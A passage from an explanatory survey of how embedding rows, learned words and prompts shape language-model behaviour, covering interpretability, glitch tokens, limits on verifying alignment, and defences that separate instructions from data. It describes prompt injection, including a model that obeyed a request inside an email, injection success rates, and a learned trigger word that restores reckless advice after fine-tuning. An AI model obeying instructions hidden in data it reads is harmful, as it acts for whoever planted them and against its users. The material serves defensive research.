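They also used the translations as prompts. On a more varied set of tasks, the translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average, so reading a vector through its own model recovers some of what the vector does but loses most of it. The training data is also flawed, because Kongsomjit and colleagues had no true description of what each vector does and used a description of its training task instead. A soft prompt that had learned a shortcut would have had the same description as one that had learned the intended task, so the translator learns to describe the task the trainer intended.

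### Asking what a new word means

A single learned word is easier to study than a whole prompt. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new word at a time to Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's embedding. The embedding started as a copy of a neutral word's embedding, such as that of "accurate" or "single". Each of the 2,100 training examples consisted of a question, a request containing the new word ("Give me a [new word] answer") and an answer that showed the concept the word was meant to express.

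They then asked the model what the word meant. In one version, the model listed synonyms. In another, it answered a twelve-item questionnaire, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one long description. Because the model might have made up its explanations, they tested each one by *plug-in evaluation*, replacing the new word in the request with the explanation and measuring whether the model behaved the same way.

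The table shows the percentage of the gap closed between the model's default behaviour and the training examples for seven simple concepts. For example, the default answers averaged 42.9 sentences, the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2, and the learned word closed 98% of that gap.

| Concept | Learned word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
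| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

They also tried five harder concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models, such as working references to islands into every answer. On four of these, the learned word did about as well as the training examples or better.

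The long descriptions did surprisingly well, given that the model never trained on any description of the words. But plug-in evaluation tests only whether an explanation produces a similar score. The description of the wrong-answer word was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut answers short and include misspellings. Such replies are almost always wrong, which may be why the description scored higher than the word it described. Hewitt and colleagues also suspect that Gemini sometimes inferred the concept from the style of the questionnaire answers, such as how often "like" appeared in them. If so, part of the explanation came from Gemini's outside view of the model's behaviour.

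When asked for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". When the experimenters then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about two thirds of the gap to the length of the training examples. The experimenters call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they work on the model but seem to people to be unrelated to the original word. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The two models have different tables and different cores, so they share a link between the word and brevity rather than a vector. Both models come from Google, and similar training data could explain the link.

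*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method on Mistral 7B, where each new word is stored as 4,096 numbers. A word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and a word for answers suited to children closed 69.2%. This time the model gave sensible synonyms, including "succinct" for the first word and "childlike" for the second. But when asked to describe child-friendly answers, it sometimes invented words such as "poornessily".

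When a request contained both words, the child-friendly word closed only 23.4% of its gap. The row and the core had not changed, so a description of the word's effect is incomplete unless it specifies what else is in the prompt.

### When the reader changes

The core never changed in these experiments, but Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained a new word in the same general way and then changed the core. In one task, the word stood for reckless advice about extreme sports. They started its row from the row for "thing" and trained it while the core was frozen. Then they froze the row and fine-tuned the core on examples of reckless advice labelled with the word.

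In OLMo 3.1 32B, the trained row for the learned word stayed close to "thing", with a cosine of 0.77. Africa and Holmes compared the activations the word produced with those from about 1,040 ordinary typed prompts. They measured the distance to the nearest prompt, in units of the typical distance between neighbouring prompts. It was an unremarkable 1.3 before fine-tuning and 22.4 afterwards. Since the row was frozen, the whole change came from the core, which had learned to respond to whatever still distinguished the row from "thing". After fine-tuning, the learned word brought back the reckless advice, but typing "thing" did not.

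The rescaling argument applies in practice here, because the same stored row meant something different once the part of the network that reads it had changed. An interpretation of a row therefore needs rechecking after every fine-tuning run.

Asking the models what the word meant didn't settle its meaning either. Before fine-tuning, Qwen most often answered "imbalance", though its answers also included "risky" and "careless". Gemma most often answered "understand" and "lied". OLMo answered "entity" and "object", much as it did for an untrained copy of "thing". Yet after fine-tuning, the word made all three models strongly favour reckless answers, so a model can evidently use a word without being able to define it.

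### Explaining one input or every input

To find the part of the core that reads an entry, researchers need a way to divide the core into parts. Most current methods do this using activations. For example, a *transcoder* is a wide, simple network trained to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input, with only a few of the transcoder's units (called features) active at a time. Researchers can then trace how strongly each active feature influenced later ones on a single prompt, which gives an *attribution graph* from the input to the prediction.

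Such a graph describes the computation that one input sets up. In the OR/AND network, the stored number $e$ is 0 for OR and 1 for AND. When both inputs are 1, the network computes $2 - 1 = 1$ for OR and $1 - 0 = 1$ for AND. Each trace is accurate, but neither shows what happens when only one input is 1, where the two functions differ. A trace of a STEM block likewise records the gate outputs for one context, and another context may open different gates. Each rank-one patch that replaces a prompt is also exact for only one query.

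A weight-based explanation describes the network before any input arrives, so it has to cover every configuration that inputs can produce. For the OR/AND network, the explanation would be that the output rises from 0 to 1 as the number of active inputs goes from $e$ to $e + 1$. This is correct for both OR and AND, but we can't tell which one the network computes without knowing $e$.

Many single-input explanations may not add up to a general one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Suppose we invent a separate set of weights for each training text, choose each set to reproduce the model's output on its own text, and declare all the other sets irrelevant to that text. Each explanation would give the right output, but together they would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works.

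### Splitting the core into simple pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, designed a weight-based method that rules out such collections. They tested it on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where piece $c$ responds to one direction $v_c$ in the incoming activations and writes its output along $u_c$. A small extra term makes the sum exact.

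Training adjusts the pieces so that the model needs as few as possible on any given input. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. The method then removes the unneeded pieces, fully or partly, in many combinations, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser selects others to change the output as much as possible. The lookup-table collection would fail this test, because leaving in some of the weights invented for other texts would ruin the output.

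The method had room for 38,912 pieces across 24 matrices but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. Many have recognisable roles, such as one that responds to the word "it". A pair of pieces, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes how the model predicts "her" after "the princess lost". One group of pieces carries information about gender forward from "princess", and another detects "lost" and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely.

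The pieces only approximate the model. The original model's loss was 2.71, and using only the pieces judged necessary raised it to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. Twenty steps of optimisation against the decomposition changed the outputs moderately, but 320 steps changed them drastically, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces do matter. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear how much robustness is needed before explanations of single inputs can be combined. They still used attribution graphs to study particular predictions, and they note that the model's output cannot be computed from such a graph alone.

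The decomposition leaves out the embedding table, which this model also uses as its unembedding. With 50,277 tokens and 768 numbers for each, the table holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. The omission matters less because the table is already divided into rows, but the method doesn't split a row into parts, such as whatever in the row for "princess" marks it as female. The roles of the pieces also depend on the table, because Bushnaq and colleagues found what each piece responds to by running text through the model, and all text enters through the table.

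One of their experiments shows how closely the core and the table are connected. They found a piece of the core that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(", and edited it so that the model tended to complete emoticons with an "o" for a mouth. They added the vector for "o" from the unembedding to the piece's output direction, so they needed an entry from the table to rewrite the core by hand. The edit worked with fairly few side effects, but fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better, and they chose this case because it looked easy.

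### Connections that exist by accident

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread paper by Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic, includes the embeddings in its analysis. Their one-layer transformer has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a running vector of 256 numbers. The model never rescales that vector, so each path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. For example, multiplying one token's embedding by another token's unembedding vector gives a single number for how much the first token directly raises the second's score as the next token. Turner and his colleagues call such a product a *virtual weight*. If we rescaled the embedding table and adjusted everything that reads it, the changes would cancel in the product, so a virtual weight doesn't have the ambiguity that a row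 of the table has by itself.

The 2.9 million parameters expanded into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, output scores, and the features of a transcoder that stands in for the feed-forward block.

Many of these connections do nothing useful. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model represents each of its 4,096 tokens with a vector of only 256 numbers, so the vectors can't all be at right angles, and useful connections between some pairs of tokens create accidental ones between others. Turner, Wu and Batson call a connection an *interference weight* if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

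They used two measures to tell these from functional weights. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions, averaged over the training text. Its *helpfulness* is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large, but other paths outweigh it, so it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and the small effect it has is harmful. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

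Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, but the remaining 30% are still far too many to read. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were at least slightly helpful on average. Preserving 90% of the total benefit would require keeping an estimated 2.4% of them, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a better choice of units would help, such as one that groups tokens by language or part of speech.

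Interference was also the original reason Anthropic's researchers explained single prompts instead of global weights. Only a few features are active on a single prompt, so accidental connections between features that never occur together don't appear. However, the explanation covers only that prompt.

### What a complete explanation names

One feature in the same model shows why a full explanation must cover attention as well as direct weights. The feature activates on line breaks inside repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position also affects it through attention in the opposite direction, and the two effects roughly add up to a constant. The direct weights alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position.

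The most important weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. In code, attention to earlier tokens such as "public" pushes the feature up by similar amounts at line breaks and at other whitespace. The embeddings of the other whitespace tokens raise the feature's threshold, so usually only a line break activates it strongly. This is an example, in a trained model, of how any embedding row can change what a neuron responds to by shifting its threshold.

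The explanation names the entries (the rows for line breaks and other whitespace), the part of the core that reads them (this feature and the attention that feeds it) and the inputs on which they interact (code with earlier declarations). If the explanation left out the entries, the feature would seem to detect any whitespace in code. If it left out the inputs, a reader would expect the feature to activate at line breaks in a novel. If it left out the part of the core that reads the entries, the rows would be numbers whose scale and sign could have been different.

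By this standard, the STAPLE experiment with "maximum" and "minimum" gives about two thirds of an explanation. It identified an entry and some of the inputs that change its effect, but not the part of the core that reads it.

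## What this means for inspecting and controlling a model

If a stored vector can determine what the core computes, an inspector needs the model's tables as well as its core, along with any adapters (small sets of added weights, such as low-rank updates), the standing prompt that an operator puts before every conversation, and the text the system retrieves while it runs. Two companies can run the same core and get quite different behaviour, because swapping a table row, adding a word or editing the prompt can alter the result without changing the core's weights.

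Most of these parts are in files that an inspector can examine in advance. Retrieved text may not exist until the model is in use, so people can only control what that text can change.

### Rows that tests never reach

The usual way to inspect a model's behaviour is to run it on a lot of text and look for problems. This uses the core's matrices at every token, but it uses a row of the embedding table only when that row's token appears.

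Suppose a token makes up one in ten million tokens of ordinary text, and a test uses one million tokens. If occurrences are independent, the chance that the test includes the token at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5%. The test would need about 30 million tokens to have a 95% chance. If the vocabulary contains 10,000 tokens this rare, the million-token test will miss about 9,050 of them.

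A single prompt containing a token doesn't properly test the token's row either, because the row's effect depends on the context. In the STAPLE experiment, the swapped rows for "maximum" reversed the answer when the prompt had no worked examples but had almost no effect when the prompt had four.

Tables partly make up for this because their rows have labels, so a tester can write prompts for each token instead of waiting for it to appear. Ten prompts for each of 256,000 tokens makes 2.56 million prompts, which is feasible. Testing every ordered pair of tokens once would take about 66 billion.

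An inspector can also compare two versions of a table and list which rows changed. If two models differ only in one row of an input table, they give identical outputs for every text that doesn't contain that row's token. A change to a core weight may affect the output for any text.

The guarantee does not hold for the many models that use the same table for input and output, because there a changed row also alters its token's score in every text. In a phrase table with hashing, many phrases share one row, so changing the row for one phrase can affect the others. The list of changed rows covers all the changed behaviour only if the core stayed the same. Africa and Holmes froze a row, fine-tuned the core, and found that the row had acquired a new effect.

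### Glitch tokens

Rows for rare tokens have caused trouble in practice. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary separately, from a smaller collection of text than the one used to train the model. Some strings, most famously "SolidGoldMagikarp", are common enough in the vocabulary text to get their own token but hardly appear in the training text. These *glitch tokens* can make a model invent things or produce garbled text. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins did early work on identifying them in 2023.

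*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find these tokens from the stored numbers. If a model has separate input and output tables, an input row gets a training signal only when its token appears in the text. Otherwise the row stays near its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training steadily reduces weights. A row with very small values therefore suggests that its token appeared rarely or never in training.

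Output rows need a different check, because every training step lowers the scores of tokens that weren't the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer all get similar updates, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of some tokens known to be unused and looked for other rows close to that average.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would make a model repeat an ordinary token, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. In OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, testing all 49,575 eligible tokens found 191 under-trained ones. Testing only the 993 most suspicious found 175 of them, so reading the table first reduced the number of tokens to test by 98% but missed about one in twelve under-trained tokens. The measurements also correlated closely with how often each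 token appeared in training. Across the models they studied, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary.

Models with the same vocabulary can have different under-trained tokens, so the problem isn't in the strings themselves. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". They confirmed only 49 and 67 in two sizes of GPT-2, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" wasn't among them.

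Recent models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It also tests whole vocabularies under a broader definition, which counts any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or measure in characters. That definition covers 11.9% of tokens in Qwen3.8-27B and 17.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. These figures don't mean that a tenth of the embedding rows are untrained, because a model can understand a word and still miscount its letters.

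Some earlier repairs edit the faulty embeddings or attach an adapter. Tang and colleagues instead replace each known glitch token with shorter tokens that spell the same string, so the model never fetches the faulty embedding. Across ten models, this repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones. A cruder method, which deletes the tokeniser rules that build glitch tokens, broke some normal tokens. In Qwen, removing "rastructure" also spoiled "Infrastructure", because the tokeniser builds the longer token from the shorter one.

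Frequent words can also be detected in a table. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a way to inspect the output matrix without running the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it found clusters of ethically concerning words along some of the matrix's strong directions, which suggests that these words appeared often in the training data.

These checks flag rows that stand out, so a well-trained row of ordinary length could pass all of them and still have an unwanted effect in some contexts. People can also deliberately put harmful behaviour into stored parameters, so an inspector can't assume every problem is an accident.

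### Is complete inspection impossible?

Some researchers argue that no inspection could ever establish that an AI system is safe. They usually rely on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953, which concerns properties of a program's behaviour rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

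One case is Turing's theorem that no program can always tell whether another program will ever print a given symbol. If a checker could do this, we could use it to find out whether any program P ever finishes. We would give the checker a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and then prints the symbol. The new program prints the symbol only if P finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program finishes, which no program can solve.

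*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to an AI system that can carry out any computation and concludes that no method can decide whether such a system is aligned. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses the halting problem to reach a similar conclusion about checking arbitrary AI models.

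Both arguments rule out a checker that works for every program, but they don't show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, anyone can verify the OR/AND network completely by trying its four inputs with each of the four values of $e$. Rice's theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as how many states a machine has or whether two tables differ in a certain row. A computer can quickly compare the two rows.

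A fixed language model with a limit on input length is also finite. It always completes a pass, and there are only finitely many texts to try, but trying them all would take too long. Gemma's vocabulary allows $10^{54}$ ten-token texts. A machine that checked a trillion of them every second would need about $10^{42}$ seconds, whereas the universe is around $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

Some methods are smarter than trying every input, but they have limits too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 proof that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. For a type of transformer in which each attention head reads exactly one position, a 2026 result puts verification in a still harder class, where the memory needed can grow exponentially. These are worst-case results,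 and a given network may be much easier to verify, but they mean that nobody should expect a general method that is both complete and fast.

The finite argument covers only the network itself. A surrounding system that lets the model write to an unlimited store and run indefinitely has no fixed bound, so it is much closer to the machines in Rice's theorem. Limits on storage and running time would make the system finite again, but checking it would take no less computation.

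### Measuring the separation of instructions from data

Since nobody can check every text a model might retrieve, designers try to limit what retrieved text can do. They want the model to follow instructions from the operator or user and treat everything else as material to work on, a goal called *instruction-data separation*.

Zverev and colleagues give an example of a model failing to separate instructions from data, with no attacker involved. They told Phi-3, a small language model, to act as an email client, summarising emails and ignoring any requests in them. One email invited the reader to a team event and asked for a reply to confirm receipt, and the model sent one.

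They define separation by moving a short request $x$ between two places. Let $g(s, d)$ be the distribution of a model's outputs when $s$ is the instruction and $d$ is the data. The separation score is the average, over many examples, of

$$D\big(g(s,\; x + d),\; g(s + x,\; d)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how different two distributions are and the plus sign joins two texts.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so the researchers count answered probes instead. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are among the instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is the remaining 20 out of 80, or 25%. The researchers call the share answered among the instructions, here 80%, the model's *utility*. The two figures have to be read together, because a model that answered only ten probes among the instructions and one of those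 in the data would score 90% for separation but be nearly useless.

The 2024 models did badly. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and the smaller GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, and in several other families the more capable model also separated less well. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped create the test. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%.

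### Marking data by rotating its embeddings

*ASIDE* doesn't need a second table for data tokens because it rotates their existing embeddings by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in each embedding two at a time and replaces each pair $(a, b)$ with $(-b, a)$. For example, $(3, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 3)$. The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it.

Before the model runs, the application determines which text is data. An email program, for instance, can label every incoming message as data. The sender can't undo the rotation by typing a marker that looks like the start of an instruction. Systems that mark the boundary with ordinary tokens are vulnerable to such fake markers.

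Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, with no examples of attacks. They compared the rotation with a standard model that had special boundary tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data. Results for four of the models were:

| Model | Separation, standard (%) | Separation, rotated (%) | Utility, standard (%) | Utility, rotated (%) |
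|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.8 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.3 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

Here the method seems to reduce utility very little. But utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% for Mistral 7B. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's fall to a brittle test, since a second measure of usefulness rose slightly. That may be right, but Mistral also had the largest gain in separation, 44.1 points, and a model that answers only a quarter of the probes provides fewer cases for measuring separation.

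Other measurements suggest that the rotation works for the intended reason. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens at the first layer, whereas in the standard model this took several layers. Zverev and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that indicates an instruction. In the standard model, 39% of probe tokens placed in the data activated this direction, compared with 15% in the rotated model. When they restored those tokens' unrotated embeddings, the rotated model carried out the probes almost twice as often. This result shows that the form of a stored vector can help determine whether text acts as program or data.

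They also tested *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read as data. Averaged over the models, the success rate of hidden instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. These reductions are useful but far from a guarantee. The method requires fine-tuning and reliable labels, and the experiments cover only single exchanges, where the role of each text is clear.

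### Whether models can enforce a boundary

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that current language models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt, because they only predict the next token. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

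Research supports much of this. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, even when its label indicates someone else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats markers and role labels as good practice but not a hard boundary. Coker (August 2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that the security organisation OWASP still ranked prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications.

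Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that perfect prevention is impossible inside an ordinary model. It has three steps:

1. Instructions and data share tokens and therefore embeddings, so an embedding alone doesn't reveal where it came from. For later layers, they assume that some overlap remains.
2. Attention lets the data affect the activations that determine what the model does.
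3. The same request can take endlessly many forms, such as paraphrases, translations and codes. Training covers only some of them, so good behaviour on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The third step shows that training can't certify a model. The word "impossible" suggests a stronger claim, which the step doesn't prove, that every model must fail on some input. Pant and colleagues also tried five kinds of injection on two models, and both models refused every harmful request, though the wording of their answers changed. The theorem is best read as a reason not to rely on such refusals.

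They compare the problem with stored-program computers, such as the 1946 design by Burks and colleagues, which keep instructions and data in one memory. Attackers later exploited programs that let incoming data overwrite memory and then run as code. One defence, which AMD added to its processors in 2003, marks regions of memory as non-executable. Pant and colleagues exempt models from their theorem if they have an equivalent mark that text can't forge, and name ASIDE as an early example. But the mark only influences a language model's computation, whereas a processor blocks marked memory from running. Some injections still worked on the rotated models, so a model can be exempt from the theorem and still be insecure.

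Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and build the mark into attention. Each token gets one of four labels: operator, the model's own output, user or trusted text, and untrusted text. The model adds a learned vector for the label to the token's embedding, and every attention head adds a number to its score that depends only on the labels of the two positions:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i, r_j}.$$

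Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the labels and $B$ is a table of sixteen numbers. Before training on injections, the entries for attention from the model's own output and user text to untrusted text are strongly negative, and the others are zero. If a trusted and an untrusted position would otherwise get equal attention, an entry of −5 reduces the untrusted one's share of their combined attention to less than 1%.

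In each of four sets of injections, 17% to 33% succeeded against an undefended Llama 3 8B, and almost none against the altered model. A judge comparing answers to ordinary requests preferred the altered model about half the time, so its general usefulness seems unharmed. This is the best evidence so far that designers can build a fairly strong boundary into a model.

In the training data's injection examples, only the hidden instruction has the untrusted label, while the document around it counts as trusted. A real application can't tell which sentence of an email is malicious, so it would have to label the whole email as untrusted, and the model would then give little weight to any of it. The comparison on ordinary requests doesn't measure this problem, because those requests come from the user and involve no untrusted documents.

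### What restrictions cost

No useful model can treat a document purely as data in the sense of the interaction test. When a model answers a question about an email, the email's words have to change which positions attention copies from and which neurons activate, so they have a program role even when the model is working properly. Designers only want to stop those words from changing the task the model carries out or the actions it takes.

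Even that line is hard to draw, because a user may want a document to determine what the model does, such as when they ask it to follow the steps in a manual or continue a pattern from worked examples. A model that never took instructions from a document would fail at both tasks.

Designers of tables face a similar choice. A row that could only add fixed amounts to the final scores would have the same effect on them in every context, so one test per row would be enough. But such a row could not select an operation the way the STAPLE row for "maximum" does. Engram's rows are in between, because the context mostly changes the strength of their effect rather than its direction. An inspector therefore has less to check than with a STEM row.

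The alternative is to leave the vectors unrestricted and limit what the whole system can do. David C recommends ordinary software safeguards for this, and he favours a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A model that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to the tool that sends emails. A hidden instruction might still distort its summary, but the model could not send anything, whatever the email made it compute. The drawback is that the user would have to send each reply personally.
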